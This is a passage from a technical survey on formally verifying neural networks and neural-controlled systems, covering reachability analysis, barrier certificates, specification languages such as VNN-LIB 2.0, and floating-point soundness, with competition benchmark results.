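| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy on the same images. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the robustness requirement itself, because a network that must ignore larger changes has less information to work with.

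At the smaller change, the wide network is more accurate but has a lower certified accuracy. This does not show that it is less robust, because certified accuracy also depends on how many cases the verifier can prove before it times out. If all the timeouts turned out to be provable, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower network.

### Acting on the answer

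If the tool reports a proof, someone should first check the query. The property holds trivially if no input satisfies P, which can happen when a typing error reverses the ends of a range, so the check should include running the network on a few inputs that satisfy P. The query must also use the same units and scaling as the software around the network. The next check is that the tool ran in a sound mode, since some tools switch to statistical methods for large networks. For a safety case, a second tool built on different code should confirm the answer. The proof may also assume exact arithmetic, which the deployed program does not use.

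A refutation is easier to check, because anyone can run the counterexample through the network. If the output violates the requirement by less than the likely rounding error, the result may differ on other hardware. With a larger violation, the requirement may be stricter than necessary for safety, like the one for vancomycin doses. The input may also correspond to a state that the system never reaches, which a stronger invariant could exclude. If neither is the case, the network needs repair.

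If the limit in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the input x = 0.5 would be a counterexample. An engineer could repair the network by changing the constant in the second unit from 0.5 to 0.4, which lowers the maximum to 0.4. But this also changes the output for every x above 0.4, so the engineer would need to check all the other requirements again. The engineer could instead cap the output at 0.4 in the surrounding software. The cap can go into the network file as one more ReLU, 0.4 − ReLU(0.4 − y), so that the solver checks it too.

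For larger networks, engineers usually add the counterexamples to the training data, retrain and verify again. Li and colleagues describe this loop, called counterexample-guided synthesis, as one way to train a controller together with its proof. The loop does not always succeed. The second motorway network of Prebet and colleagues still failed after retraining. Results on the competition benchmark cersyve are more encouraging. The benchmark contains networks meant to certify that a control system stays safe, each in a pre-trained and a fine-tuned version. Three tools refuted six of the 12 networks and proved the other six. The even split suggests that fine-tuning repaired the faulty networks, although Ladner and colleagues do not list the results by version.

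"Unknown" and "timeout" are not evidence for or against the requirement. More time, tighter bounds or another tool may settle the question. If not, retraining the network for verifiability or using a smaller one often works better than waiting. It also helps to divide P into regions and report which ones the tool has proved. In the example, interval bounds with a single split at zero prove the requirement for negative x but leave it undecided for positive x. The engineer can then concentrate on the undecided half, or use the network only on the proved half and a simpler controller on the rest.

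## Checking the network and the physical system together over time

A proof that a network meets its requirement shows that the whole loop is safe only if the requirement comes from an invariant, and for many systems nobody has found one. *Reachability analysis*, which does not need an invariant, calculates the *reachable set*, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time, starting from any allowed initial state. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so tools calculate an over-approximation. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for the period the calculation covers.

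### One control period at a time

For a controller that reads the state at fixed intervals, the algorithm is:

1. Enclose the current states in a set with a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's output over that whole set.
3. Push the set through the plant equations for one control period, allowing every output within the bounds. Enclose the states along the way as well as those at the end.
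4. Compare the enclosure with the unsafe set. If they overlap, try a more precise enclosure or report "unknown".
5. Return to step 2 with the states at the end of the period.

The cruise-control problem from the ARCH-COMP competition shows how this works. A rear car, controlled by a network, follows a front car that suddenly slows down. If v is the rear car's speed, a its acceleration and u the network's command, Sasaki and colleagues give the equation

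a′ = −2a + 2u − 0.0001v²

The last term is air drag. The front car follows the same equation with a constant command of −2. It starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and the rear car starts between 10 and 11 metres along at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. Both cars start with zero acceleration. The network updates its command every 0.1 seconds, so the algorithm needs 50 rounds to cover the problem's five seconds.

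The gap must always be at least 10 + 1.4v metres. At the start, the smallest possible gap is 90 − 11 = 79 metres. The largest required gap is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 metres, so the initial margin is at least 26.72 metres.

Suppose step 2 shows that the network's first command lies between −1 and 1 (the real bounds depend on the weights). After 0.1 seconds, the rear car's acceleration is then between about −0.19 and 0.17, and its speed is between 29.99 and 30.21. The front car is still faster, so the gap has grown slightly, to between about 79.2 and 100.2 metres.

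The algorithm has to bound the network's output again in every round. If it reused the range from −1 to 1 for all five seconds, it would have to allow for a rear car that receives the command 1 throughout. That car would end up about 57 metres behind the front car at a speed that requires a gap of 58 metres, and the proof would fail. With new bounds in each round, the analysis can account for how the network responds as the gap closes. All four tools in the 2026 competition prove the property, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

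### Why the enclosures grow

Each round starts from an over-approximation, so errors can build up even if the real system is settling down. For example, if a plant's next state is x + u and its controller returns u = −x/2, the state halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A method that tracks only these two ranges doesn't account for u being negative whenever x is positive, so it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps it allows values up to about 58, although the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

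*Zonotopes* preserve this kind of relationship. A zonotope consists of all points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q

where c is a centre, the g's are fixed vectors called generators, and each β can take any value from −1 to 1. In the example, x = β₁ and u = −0.5β₁, so the next state is 0.5β₁, which is exact. Any linear operation on a zonotope is exact, including rotation. Boxes handle rotation badly. If a square turns by 45 degrees at each step and a tool encloses the result in an upright square every time, the enclosure is 16 times too wide after eight steps, when the real square is back where it started.

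Nonlinear operations still introduce errors. For an input β₁ between −1 and 1, ReLU(β₁) lies within 0.25 of the line 0.5β₁ + 0.25, so the tool writes the output as 0.5β₁ + 0.25 + 0.25β₂, where the new β₂ stands for the unknown error. Every unit whose input can change sign adds another such term in every round. The tool must sometimes merge terms to keep the calculation manageable, which loses more information. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the β's and so can describe curved sets.

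Verification tools often use *Taylor models* for the plant equations. A Taylor model is a polynomial in time and the initial state, plus an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. For the equation x′ = −x over 0.1 seconds, one such model is x₀(1 − t + t²/2), with an error of at most 0.00017 times the size of x₀. The model covers every moment in the period, so the analysis cannot miss a violation between two readings. JuliaReach combines Taylor models for the plant with zonotopes for the network, while CROWN-Reach combines them with the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN.

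### What splitting the starting set costs

A tool can reduce these errors by dividing the starting set into pieces and analysing each one separately. In the halving example, the range method gives a bound of 1.5 after one step. With two pieces the bound is 1, and with ten it is 0.6, close to the true value of 0.5. But each piece still grows 50% wider at every step, so the tool would need about 58 times as many pieces to reach the same precision ten steps later.

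Splitting more quantities also multiplies the number of pieces to check. Cutting six uncertain quantities in half gives 64 pieces, and cutting each into ten gives a million. Tools therefore split only the quantities that matter most. For the robot navigation problem, CROWN-Reach divides only the two starting coordinates. It uses 640 pieces for the controller trained in the standard way and 25 for the one trained to tolerate uncertainty.

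A better enclosure can make much of the splitting unnecessary. In TORA, the cart-on-a-spring problem, JuliaReach needs 240 pieces and 66 seconds for one of the controllers. CROWN-Reach proves the same property with 12 pieces in about 3 seconds.

### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

The 12 problems use small networks, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table shows the times for seven cases in which the property appears to hold:

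| Problem | Control decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 20 | Unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 227 s, smaller starting set | Unknown | No entry |
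| Spacecraft docking | 40 | Unknown | No entry | Unknown |

The fourth tool, immrax, reported results for six cases, but for continuous controllers, so the table leaves it out.

No tool is best on every problem. CROWN-Reach is three times as fast as CORA on the standard navigation controller but a hundred times slower on the quadrotor, where it splits the starting set into 1,024 pieces.

The quadrotor is hard to verify because the analysis must cover 50 passes through the network and a plant with 12 state variables. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, which is tiny compared with the image networks that solvers can check in isolation, so network size does not explain which problems are hard.

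The nonlinear speed limit is probably not the only reason the docking problem remains unsolved, because CORA's enclosure of the spacecraft's position also grows uncontrollably, even before the speed limit is considered. JuliaReach proves the property if the range of each starting speed component is halved. At the closest and fastest start, this increases the margin below the speed limit from 0.007 to about 0.2 metres per second, leaving far more room for over-approximation.

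Showing that a property fails is much easier than proving that it holds, since one run that violates it is enough. JuliaReach refutes the airplane property in 2 seconds by computing the trajectory from a single starting point, with guaranteed error bounds. The trajectory violates the limits within seven control periods.

In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, by Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), the four tools proved or refuted nearly the same cases as in the previous year. The main change was in speed, with JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14.

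### Working backwards from the goal

Forward analysis is least precise in its last steps, because they start from the loosest enclosures. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) replaces some of these steps with backward analysis.

To prove that a system avoids unsafe states, FABRIC over-approximates the states from which the system *may* become unsafe within the last few steps. The forward enclosure must not overlap this backward set when the two analyses meet, and must not contain any unsafe states before then. To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC under-approximates the states from which the system *must* reach it, since including even one state that misses the goal could make the proof wrong.

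Akinwande and colleagues tested FABRIC on three systems from the competition, but with their own ReLU controllers in three sizes. On a simple car model with 50 steps, of which FABRIC analysed 47 forward and three backward, it was 4.4 to 7.6 times as fast as forward analysis on each property. Forward analysis checks both properties in one run, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so the speed-up for the two together was between 2.2 and 3.7. On TORA, FABRIC was three to five times slower. For the rotating body in the attitude-control problem, it proved the avoidance property about 1.7 times as fast, but took longer on the goal property and about twice as long overall. Backward analysis is therefore worth trying when forward analysis takes many minutes, but not when it takes seconds.

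### Branch and bound for the whole loop

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends the branch-and-bound method for single networks to closed loops. Its tool, CLIPPER, joins the copies of the network and plant for all the time steps into one large calculation. CLIPPER first encloses the states at each step in a box, which is fast but discards relationships between variables. If this is too imprecise, it bounds later states directly in terms of the starting state. It can also split the set of states at any step and the units of the network.

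Splitting in the middle of a run gives a modest benefit. In a test with 96 pieces on two problems, it made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took 15% to 25% longer.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett report that CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 instances from the 2025 competition and CORA solved eight. These totals include instances whose property does not hold, where a tool only had to compute an enclosure. CLIPPER proved the property in six instances and CORA in five. On cruise control, CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds and CORA took 60, but CLIPPER was slower on the car model and both navigation controllers, probably because its boxes fit rotating sets badly. Neither tool solved the quadrotor or docking problem.

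All these results are for discrete-time versions of the problems, so they do not carry over to the continuous plant. The single-pendulum property and two of the TORA properties fail in the discrete-time versions, although several tools have proved them for the continuous plant.

### Guarantees without a time limit

The cruise-control proof covers only the first five seconds. Reachability analysis can sometimes remove this time limit. If every state at the end of a round lies inside the set of states from which that round started, later rounds can only reach states the analysis has already covered. The starting set is then an invariant, and if the covered states are all safe, the system stays safe indefinitely.

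A *barrier certificate* proves the same thing without following the system through time. It is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- B is positive for every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative for every initial state.
- Wherever B is zero, it is decreasing as the system moves.

A run that starts safely would have to cross the surface where B is zero to become unsafe, and the third condition prevents this.

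Suppose a controller gives a cart on a rail the acceleration −x − v, where x is its distance from the centre and v its velocity. Both start between −0.5 and 0.5, and the cart must stay less than 1.2 units from the centre. A suitable certificate is

B = x² + xv + v² − 1

B meets all three conditions. In the starting set, B is at most 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. Since x² + xv + v² is never less than 0.75x², B is at least 0.08 once the cart is 1.2 units away. The rate of change of B is −(x² + xv + v²), which equals −1 wherever B is zero.

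The same calculation limits how much error a network can have. If its output differs from −x − v by δ, the rate of change of B increases by (x + 2v)δ. Where B is zero, x + 2v lies between −2 and 2, so any network with an error below 0.5 there keeps the cart safe. This assumes that the network reacts continuously. If it reads the state at intervals, part of the 0.5 must allow for changes in the state between readings. The safe-distance condition for the motorway car, which its developers proved in differential dynamic logic, plays the same role as B.

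A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. For the cart, V = x² + xv + v² is a Lyapunov function because its rate of change is −V. After five seconds, V is below 1% of its starting value, and the cart continues towards the centre.

A network verifier can check such functions. For a system that moves in steps, Li and colleagues ask α,β-CROWN to prove that every state x in a box satisfies one of two conditions:

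- V(x) is at least some limit ρ.
- The next state is still in the box, and its V is at most (1 − κ)V(x), for a fixed positive κ.

Because of the first condition, the check skips the corners of the box, where even a good certificate often fails. If the check succeeds, every run that starts in the box with V below ρ converges to the target. The query covers only one step, so errors do not accumulate over hundreds of decisions. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), a similar one-step condition for barrier certificates guarantees safety at every later step.

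Finding the certificate is the hard part. Many groups now train a second network to serve as B and use a solver to look for states that violate the conditions. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) points out that most of these methods rely on logic solvers, which scale poorly to deep networks. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) avoid the separate check. During training, they pass zonotopes through the certificate network and penalise any violation that the resulting bounds allow, so a penalty of zero proves that the conditions hold. The surface where B is zero moves as the weights change, so the method must enclose it again each round by splitting the state space and discarding regions that cannot contain a zero.

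The system may still be safe if training never reaches zero loss. A different certificate might exist, or the bounds might be too loose.

### Repairing a controller that fails

If reachability analysis finds a possible crash, changing the action just before the crash may not prevent it. A car, for example, may already be going too fast to stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which uses the failed analysis to find an earlier correction.

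ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose one action for each cell. The controllers in the experiments are trained networks that convert exactly into logic circuits. When the forward analysis reaches an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for another action that avoids it. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches for a safe continuation that is one step longer. Two corrections may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver combines them before the forward analysis resumes. The procedure always terminates, and any controller it certifies is safe in the plant model. It can miss an existing repair if its enclosures are too loose or its search omits the necessary actions.

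In a cruise-control problem with a front car at constant speed, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe without a time limit. This took about 2 seconds and changed 8% of the cells when ReachECO was given the states that make a crash unavoidable, and took 19 seconds and changed 13% of the cells when it wasn't. Retraining the same kind of controller on counterexamples, with those states also given, took 25 seconds and changed 97% of its behaviour.

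For the docking problem, Kresse and colleagues trained three controllers of their own and certified each in 15 to 65 minutes. Their starting region contains the one used in the competition, and the property they verified also requires the spacecraft to dock, which takes more than 850 steps. One controller needed no changes and another needed five. The third had violated the speed limit in about a quarter of simulated runs from the starting region, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

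This suggests that someone free to choose the controller can gain more from a type that is easy to verify than from a better tool. It doesn't solve the published docking problem, which specifies a particular network. The proofs also depend on enclosures of the plant's motion that Kresse and colleagues derived specially for each problem, so an assessor would have to check those too.

A repair does not always mean that the original controller was dangerous. For a car based on the navigation problem, 1,000 simulated runs produced no violation, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and certified the result. The simulated runs had almost never visited some of those cells, so the violation may have been either a rare fault or an artefact of the over-approximation.

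## Connecting the verified network to the program that runs it

A solver proves a property of a mathematical function of normalised numbers. The device runs a program that takes inputs in metres and seconds, rounds after almost every operation, and often contains a converted copy of the network. Because of any one of these differences, the theorem may not apply to the device, even though it is true.

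### From metres and seconds to normalised inputs

Networks usually train better when their inputs have similar sizes, so engineers rescale each quantity before passing it to the network. Cordeiro and colleagues call this conversion the *embedding*, e, and the conversion of the output back to a physical quantity the *unembedding*, u. If f is the network, the rest of the software works with u∘f∘e, which embeds the input, applies the network, and then unembeds the output.

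Suppose a network receives the distance d to an obstacle and the car's speed v, and chooses how hard to brake. In the training data, the distance has a mean of 100 metres and a standard deviation of 40, and the speed has a mean of 15 m/s and a standard deviation of 10. The embedding is

x₀ = (d − 100)/40 and x₁ = (v − 15)/10

and the software turns the output y into a deceleration of 3 + 2y m/s². One requirement is that the car brake at 5 m/s² or more whenever the obstacle is 40 to 50 metres away and the speed is 15 to 20 m/s. If the brakes act at once, a car travelling at 20 m/s then stops in exactly 40 metres. Converting each limit gives the requirement on the network:

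if −1.5 ≤ x₀ ≤ −1.25 and 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5, then y ≥ 1

The *embedding gap* is the difference between these two statements. A solver can check the second, but an engineer is unlikely to spot a mistake in it. Suppose someone recalculates the mean distance from a larger data set, gets 120 metres, and updates the constant in the car's software. An obstacle 40 to 50 metres away now gives an x₀ between −2 and −1.75, which the proof does not cover. The network still satisfies its requirement, but the car may not brake.

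The proof about the whole system relies on the physical requirement, but the solver checks only the network requirement. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore add a statement that any network satisfying the network requirement also satisfies the physical one once e and u are added.

Proving this statement closes the embedding gap. The proof takes a few lines of algebra in the braking example, but inputs that represent categories are harder to handle. If a network receives "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the query can list the two values as separate cases, but each additional yes/no input doubles the number of cases. Queries therefore often allow every value from 0 to 1. A proof over this range still holds for 0 and 1, but the solver may return a counterexample at a value such as 0.97, which represents neither "no" nor "yes".

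Researchers have paid little attention to this part of the system. Dolcetti and colleagues note that few verification methods cover the data processing stage, although errors at that stage affect every later one.

### What VNN-LIB and ONNX could not express

Most solvers read the network from an ONNX file and the requirement from a VNN-LIB file. In the first version of VNN-LIB, a query lists conditions on numbered inputs and outputs, and the solver looks for values that meet all of them. The user must therefore write the violation instead of the requirement, which in the braking example means y < 1 instead of y ≥ 1. This version has no functions or array operations to shorten a query. Cordeiro and colleagues show a robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

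*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes more serious problems with the first version. It had no formal grammar, so solvers adopted incompatible variants. It also had no precise definition of what a query means, and no way to specify whether numbers were real or floating-point. Each query could refer to only one network, with one input and one output. To compare a network with its retrained version, people had to merge the two into a single ONNX file, so the solver analysed a file that nobody would deploy.

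ONNX is no more precise. Its documentation describes the convolution operator, the basic operation of most image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. For some other operators, it refers readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. The format does not fix the order of additions, and that order can change the result on a real machine. A working group formed in 2024 is preparing a safety-related profile, a subset of ONNX with a precise meaning. Roy and colleagues report that the profile still had no release date in 2026.

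Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers of VNN-LIB 2.0, announced its release on the mailing list *vnn-list* on 14 December 2025. A query now declares each network, the shapes of its inputs and outputs, and the type of number they contain. It can also refer to values inside a network. It can declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights, so that a solver can reuse calculations for one when it analyses the other. An engineer can therefore ask directly whether a retrained or compressed network stays close to the original.

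The number types help an assessor most because they make explicit in the query an assumption about arithmetic that was previously hidden in the solver. If a query uses the type float32, the solver must reason about 32-bit floating-point numbers. If it uses the type real, the solver may assume exact arithmetic, and the query's author accepts that the result may not hold on the device.

VNN-LIB 2.0 still doesn't define what an ONNX network computes. Roy and colleagues leave this to a separate "network theory" for each version of ONNX, so that the standard doesn't have to change whenever ONNX does. They checked the standard's internal consistency in the proof assistant Agda. But until somebody writes such a theory for floating-point ONNX, the meaning of a float32 query depends partly on the informal documentation.

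### One specification for several tools

VNN-LIB 2.0 queries still refer to the network's own inputs, so the embedding gap remains. Engineers can write requirements at a higher level in the languages CAISAR and Vehicle, and a compiler then produces the queries.

CAISAR extends WhyML, the language of the program-verification platform Why3, with vectors, networks and data sets. It can send one specification to many different solvers and handles requirements on several networks. Why3 can also pass proof goals to proof assistants, which offers a way to connect the network to the surrounding program. However, Cordeiro and colleagues' comparison of tools lists only Vehicle as addressing the embedding gap.

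In *Vehicle*, the specification contains the embedding. For the braking network, the user would define the two conversions, combine them with the network, and state the requirement in metres and metres per second. The compiler then works out the conditions on x₀, x₁ and y and sends them to the solver Marabou. If Marabou finds no violation, Vehicle exports the original requirement to a proof assistant for use in a proof about the whole system. Vehicle can load the means and standard deviations from the file the training program used, as *Vancomycert* did for its drug controller, so nobody has to copy them by hand.

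This approach has three limits. Vehicle's solver queries must be linear, so an embedding that uses a logarithm or a sine needs separate treatment. The proof assistant accepts the solver's result as an axiom, without checking it. The specification only describes the embedding, and the device runs a separate version, typically in C, so somebody has to show that the two agree. Vehicle also supports fewer solvers than CAISAR, so a team that wants a second solver to confirm the result may prefer CAISAR.

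### Why the order of additions matters

A 32-bit floating-point number stores 24 significant binary digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both results are 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and the order in which it adds them depends on the compiler, the mathematical library, the processor and the number of inputs it handles at once.

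Rounding can also break properties that are obvious mathematically. SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU, computes x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, this always increases with x. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic, where the result is 0.9375 for an input of 15 but 0.93749994 for an input about 0.000003 larger.

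Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), used floating-point errors to find inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers. Developers can protect a verifier against its own rounding errors by rounding every bound outwards, but this makes it sound only for the ideal network. Szász and colleagues distinguish this theoretical soundness from practical soundness, which requires the bounds to also contain every output the deployed network can produce.

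To test the difference, they built image classifiers with hidden behaviour that depends on the computing environment. The networks classified about 98% of test images correctly in some environments and almost none in others. For one network, processing ten images at a time instead of one on the same graphics processor changed the result. Every verifier they tested missed hidden behaviour that appeared only at a numerical precision different from the verifier's own.

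Szász and colleagues also prove when interval bounds, the simplest method, are safe to use. The bounds hold for the device if it always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order, uses the same precision, and rounds outward. They may not hold if the order is unknown or varies between runs.

### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

Szász and colleagues designed their networks to deceive. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested ordinary networks as well. The certifier used in the test is formally proved correct and calculates in exact fractions, so the only rounding was in the networks themselves. It accepts an image if the winning class leads every other class by more than Lε, where ε is the largest allowed change to the image and L limits how fast the lead can shrink as the image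 changes.

Murray found false certificates for each of three ordinary image classifiers, but only for input changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. A search found none at the sizes normally used to test these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then altered the weights to increase the rounding errors while barely affecting accuracy. With the altered weights, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits at the normal sizes, and 2.5% and 7.9% of those for the other two classifiers. These are minimum figures, because the search can miss counterexamples.

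Rounding is therefore a minor risk for a network that a team trained itself and that meets its requirement by a wide margin. The risk is greater if the weights come from a supplier or the proof has almost no margin. In both cases a team can bound the rounding error, which is often easier than verifying the floating-point network directly.

For a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most about

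n × 0.00000006 × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

in 32-bit arithmetic, whatever the order of the additions, provided that no number becomes too large or too small for the format. For 100 products whose absolute values add up to 50, the limit is about 0.0003. Later layers can enlarge this error and add their own, so the calculation has to continue to the output. If the total for the braking network is below 0.01, the team can ask the solver to prove y ≥ 1.01 instead of y ≥ 1. The deployed network then meets the original requirement despite rounding.

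Murray's new certifier works in a similar way. It calculates how far rounding could move the outputs for any input within the allowed change, and adds this amount to the required lead. It takes milliseconds per image and rejects every certificate that the searches had refuted. Most of the models lose few certificates. The method covers fully connected networks with activation functions that need no rounding, such as ReLU, which excludes sigmoid and tanh. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program that has not been proved correct.

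### Networks that use integers

Small devices often run *quantised* networks, whose weights and intermediate values are integers, usually 8 bits long. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless a total overflows, so this source of uncertainty disappears. But the quantised network computes a different function from the original, and the difference can be large. If 8-bit weights cover the range from −1 to 1, rounding can change each weight by about 0.004. With 100 inputs of size up to 1, a single sum can change by about 0.4, over a thousand times the floating-point error in the previous example.

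A proof about the original network therefore needs a large margin to cover the quantised one, so verifying the quantised network itself is usually better. This requires different solvers. Cordeiro and colleagues describe methods based on integer programming and on logical formulas about individual bits. For some networks whose weights take only two values, verification reduces to a problem with only true-or-false variables. It is safer to quantise before the final verification, since a proof of the earlier version may no longer apply.

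### Verifying the network as C code

In principle, software verifiers could avoid these difficulties by analysing the program that the device runs, including its rounding. The benchmark in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, tests how well this works. Its 912 C programs range from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property holds in 450 of them and fails in 462. Eight verifiers, in their 2024 competition versions, had 15 minutes for each program:

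| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

PeSCo's ten errors are the most dangerous, because it reported false properties as proved. All the wrong answers from CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer were false alarms, which waste time but do not hide a fault. Some correct answers may have been luck, because the study did not require evidence for them.

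On average, the verifiers solved 42% of the programs containing a single network layer, but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. CBMC correctly solved 80 of the 296 programs with controllers from the neural network competition, and no other verifier solved any. The complete networks that ESBMC solved mostly had layers of only a few units. Specialised network solvers can handle networks with millions of parameters, but they ignore most of the details that make the C code hard to verify.

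Some of the trouble comes from functions such as tanh and exp. The 1999 C standard leaves their accuracy to each implementation, so a verifier may have to assume that they can return almost any value. Supplying the source code of the MUSL mathematical library reduced CBMC's errors from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with little change in their correct answers. But PeSCo's false proofs rose from 10 to 27, and ESBMC solved fewer programs and made three errors. It is safer to avoid these functions in a network that must be verified, which is another advantage of ReLU.

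The software-verification competition SV-COMP added the first version of the benchmark for 2024 and the second for 2026. After the first addition, several developers corrected their tools and the number of wrong answers fell sharply. The second version has had less effect so far.

Software verifiers are better used for what they can do now, such as checking single layers, array limits and the conversion code around the network. A person or an AI agent could then use a proof assistant to prove that the general code for a layer computes the right sum within a known rounding error. The proof would apply to any weights, so it would not need repeating after retraining. A network solver would handle the particular weights. In Murray's work, generative AI helped to write the Rocq proofs while Murray checked the definitions, axioms and main theorems, which suggests that such proofs are becoming practical.

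### Bugs in verifiers and checkable proofs

Verifiers are large programs that contain bugs too, and these can go unnoticed for a long time. On NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the 2023 version of ESBMC gives 436 correct answers and 295 wrong ones. ESBMC's developers, who include all the creators of the benchmark, traced most of the sudden rise in errors to a bug in its implementation of k-induction, a method for reasoning about loops. They discovered the bug only when they released the first NeuroCodeBench. The 2024 version gives 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, the 2025 version gives 231 and ten, and the 2026 version gives 114 and none. An assessor should therefore record the exact version of a tool and not assume that a newer one is better.

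A *proof certificate* is a record of the verifier's proof that a much smaller program can check, so users don't have to trust the verifier. For the two-unit network in the account of constraint solving, the certificate would list the two cases, x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, and the inequalities that combine to rule out a violation in each case.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every x and that the stated combination of inequalities gives a contradiction in each case. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the cases. For larger networks, the certificate also lists the number to multiply each inequality by before adding them. Certificates can become very long, because a search with a million cases needs an argument for each.

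Marabou can produce such certificates for networks built from ReLUs and similar functions. Its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could make it accept a wrong proof. Researchers have written another checker in Imandra, a language that supports exact arithmetic and formal proofs about programs, but this checker is slower. Cordeiro and colleagues list no certificates for α,β-CROWN, and VNN-LIB still has no standard format for them.

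SV-COMP has gone further with conventional software. According to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, 16 validators examined 229,118 pieces of evidence from verifiers of C programs in 2026. In its floating-point category, however, the competition supports only evidence of violations, so validators cannot check claims that a program is correct.

A certificate also covers only the query. If the query contains the wrong normalisation constants or assumes exact arithmetic, even a perfect checker will accept a proof that does not apply to the device.

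### The order of checks

The order matters because a change at one stage can invalidate the results of later stages. A team can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the weights, the normalisation constants and the number format, quantising the network if the device needs it. Record a digital fingerprint of each file.
2. Write the requirement in physical units and let a tool such as Vehicle derive the query. Convert a few limits by hand to check it.
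3. Export the network and compare its outputs with those of the trained model, including at the edges of the permitted input range. Record the ONNX version.
4. Bound the rounding error for the device's precision. Tighten the requirement by that amount, or use a solver that models the device's arithmetic.
5. Run the network solver on the exported file. Check its certificate or, if it can't produce one, confirm the result with a second solver.
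6. Generate the C code and verify that it stays within its arrays and converts units as the specification describes. Prove or test that each layer matches the exported network within the error allowed in step 4.
7. Compile without options that let the compiler rearrange floating-point operations, unless the error bound covers every order. A verified compiler such as CompCert reduces the risk that compilation changes the program's behaviour.
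8. Run the final program on the real hardware with the test inputs from step 3 and any earlier counterexamples. Extract the weights and constants from the executable and compare them with the recorded files.

Steps 3 and 8 are tests, so they can reveal a mismatch but cannot prove that none exists. Real counterexamples are useful here because they usually still work after translation. NeuroCodeBench converted competition networks to C and reproduced the reported violations for 206 of 208 properties. For the other two, none of the reported counterexamples worked in the C program.

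After retraining, the team has to start again from step 1, though it can reuse the general proofs about the layer code. After switching to a new compiler or processor, the team has to return to step 4 if the switch changes the precision or the order of operations, and to step 7 if it doesn't.

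## When the network reads images

A solver needs an input condition, such as a distance between 40 and 50 metres. For a camera, that condition would have to describe every image the system might receive in a given state, and nobody has a formula for that set. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write such a system as four steps:

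image = g(state, environment)

estimate = h(image)

command = π(estimate)

next state = f(state, command)

Engineers know the control rule π, can inspect the weights of the network h, and usually have a model f of the plant. They lack a model of g, which depends on the sun, rain, dirt on the lens and marks on the road. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method models the range of real-world images mathematically.

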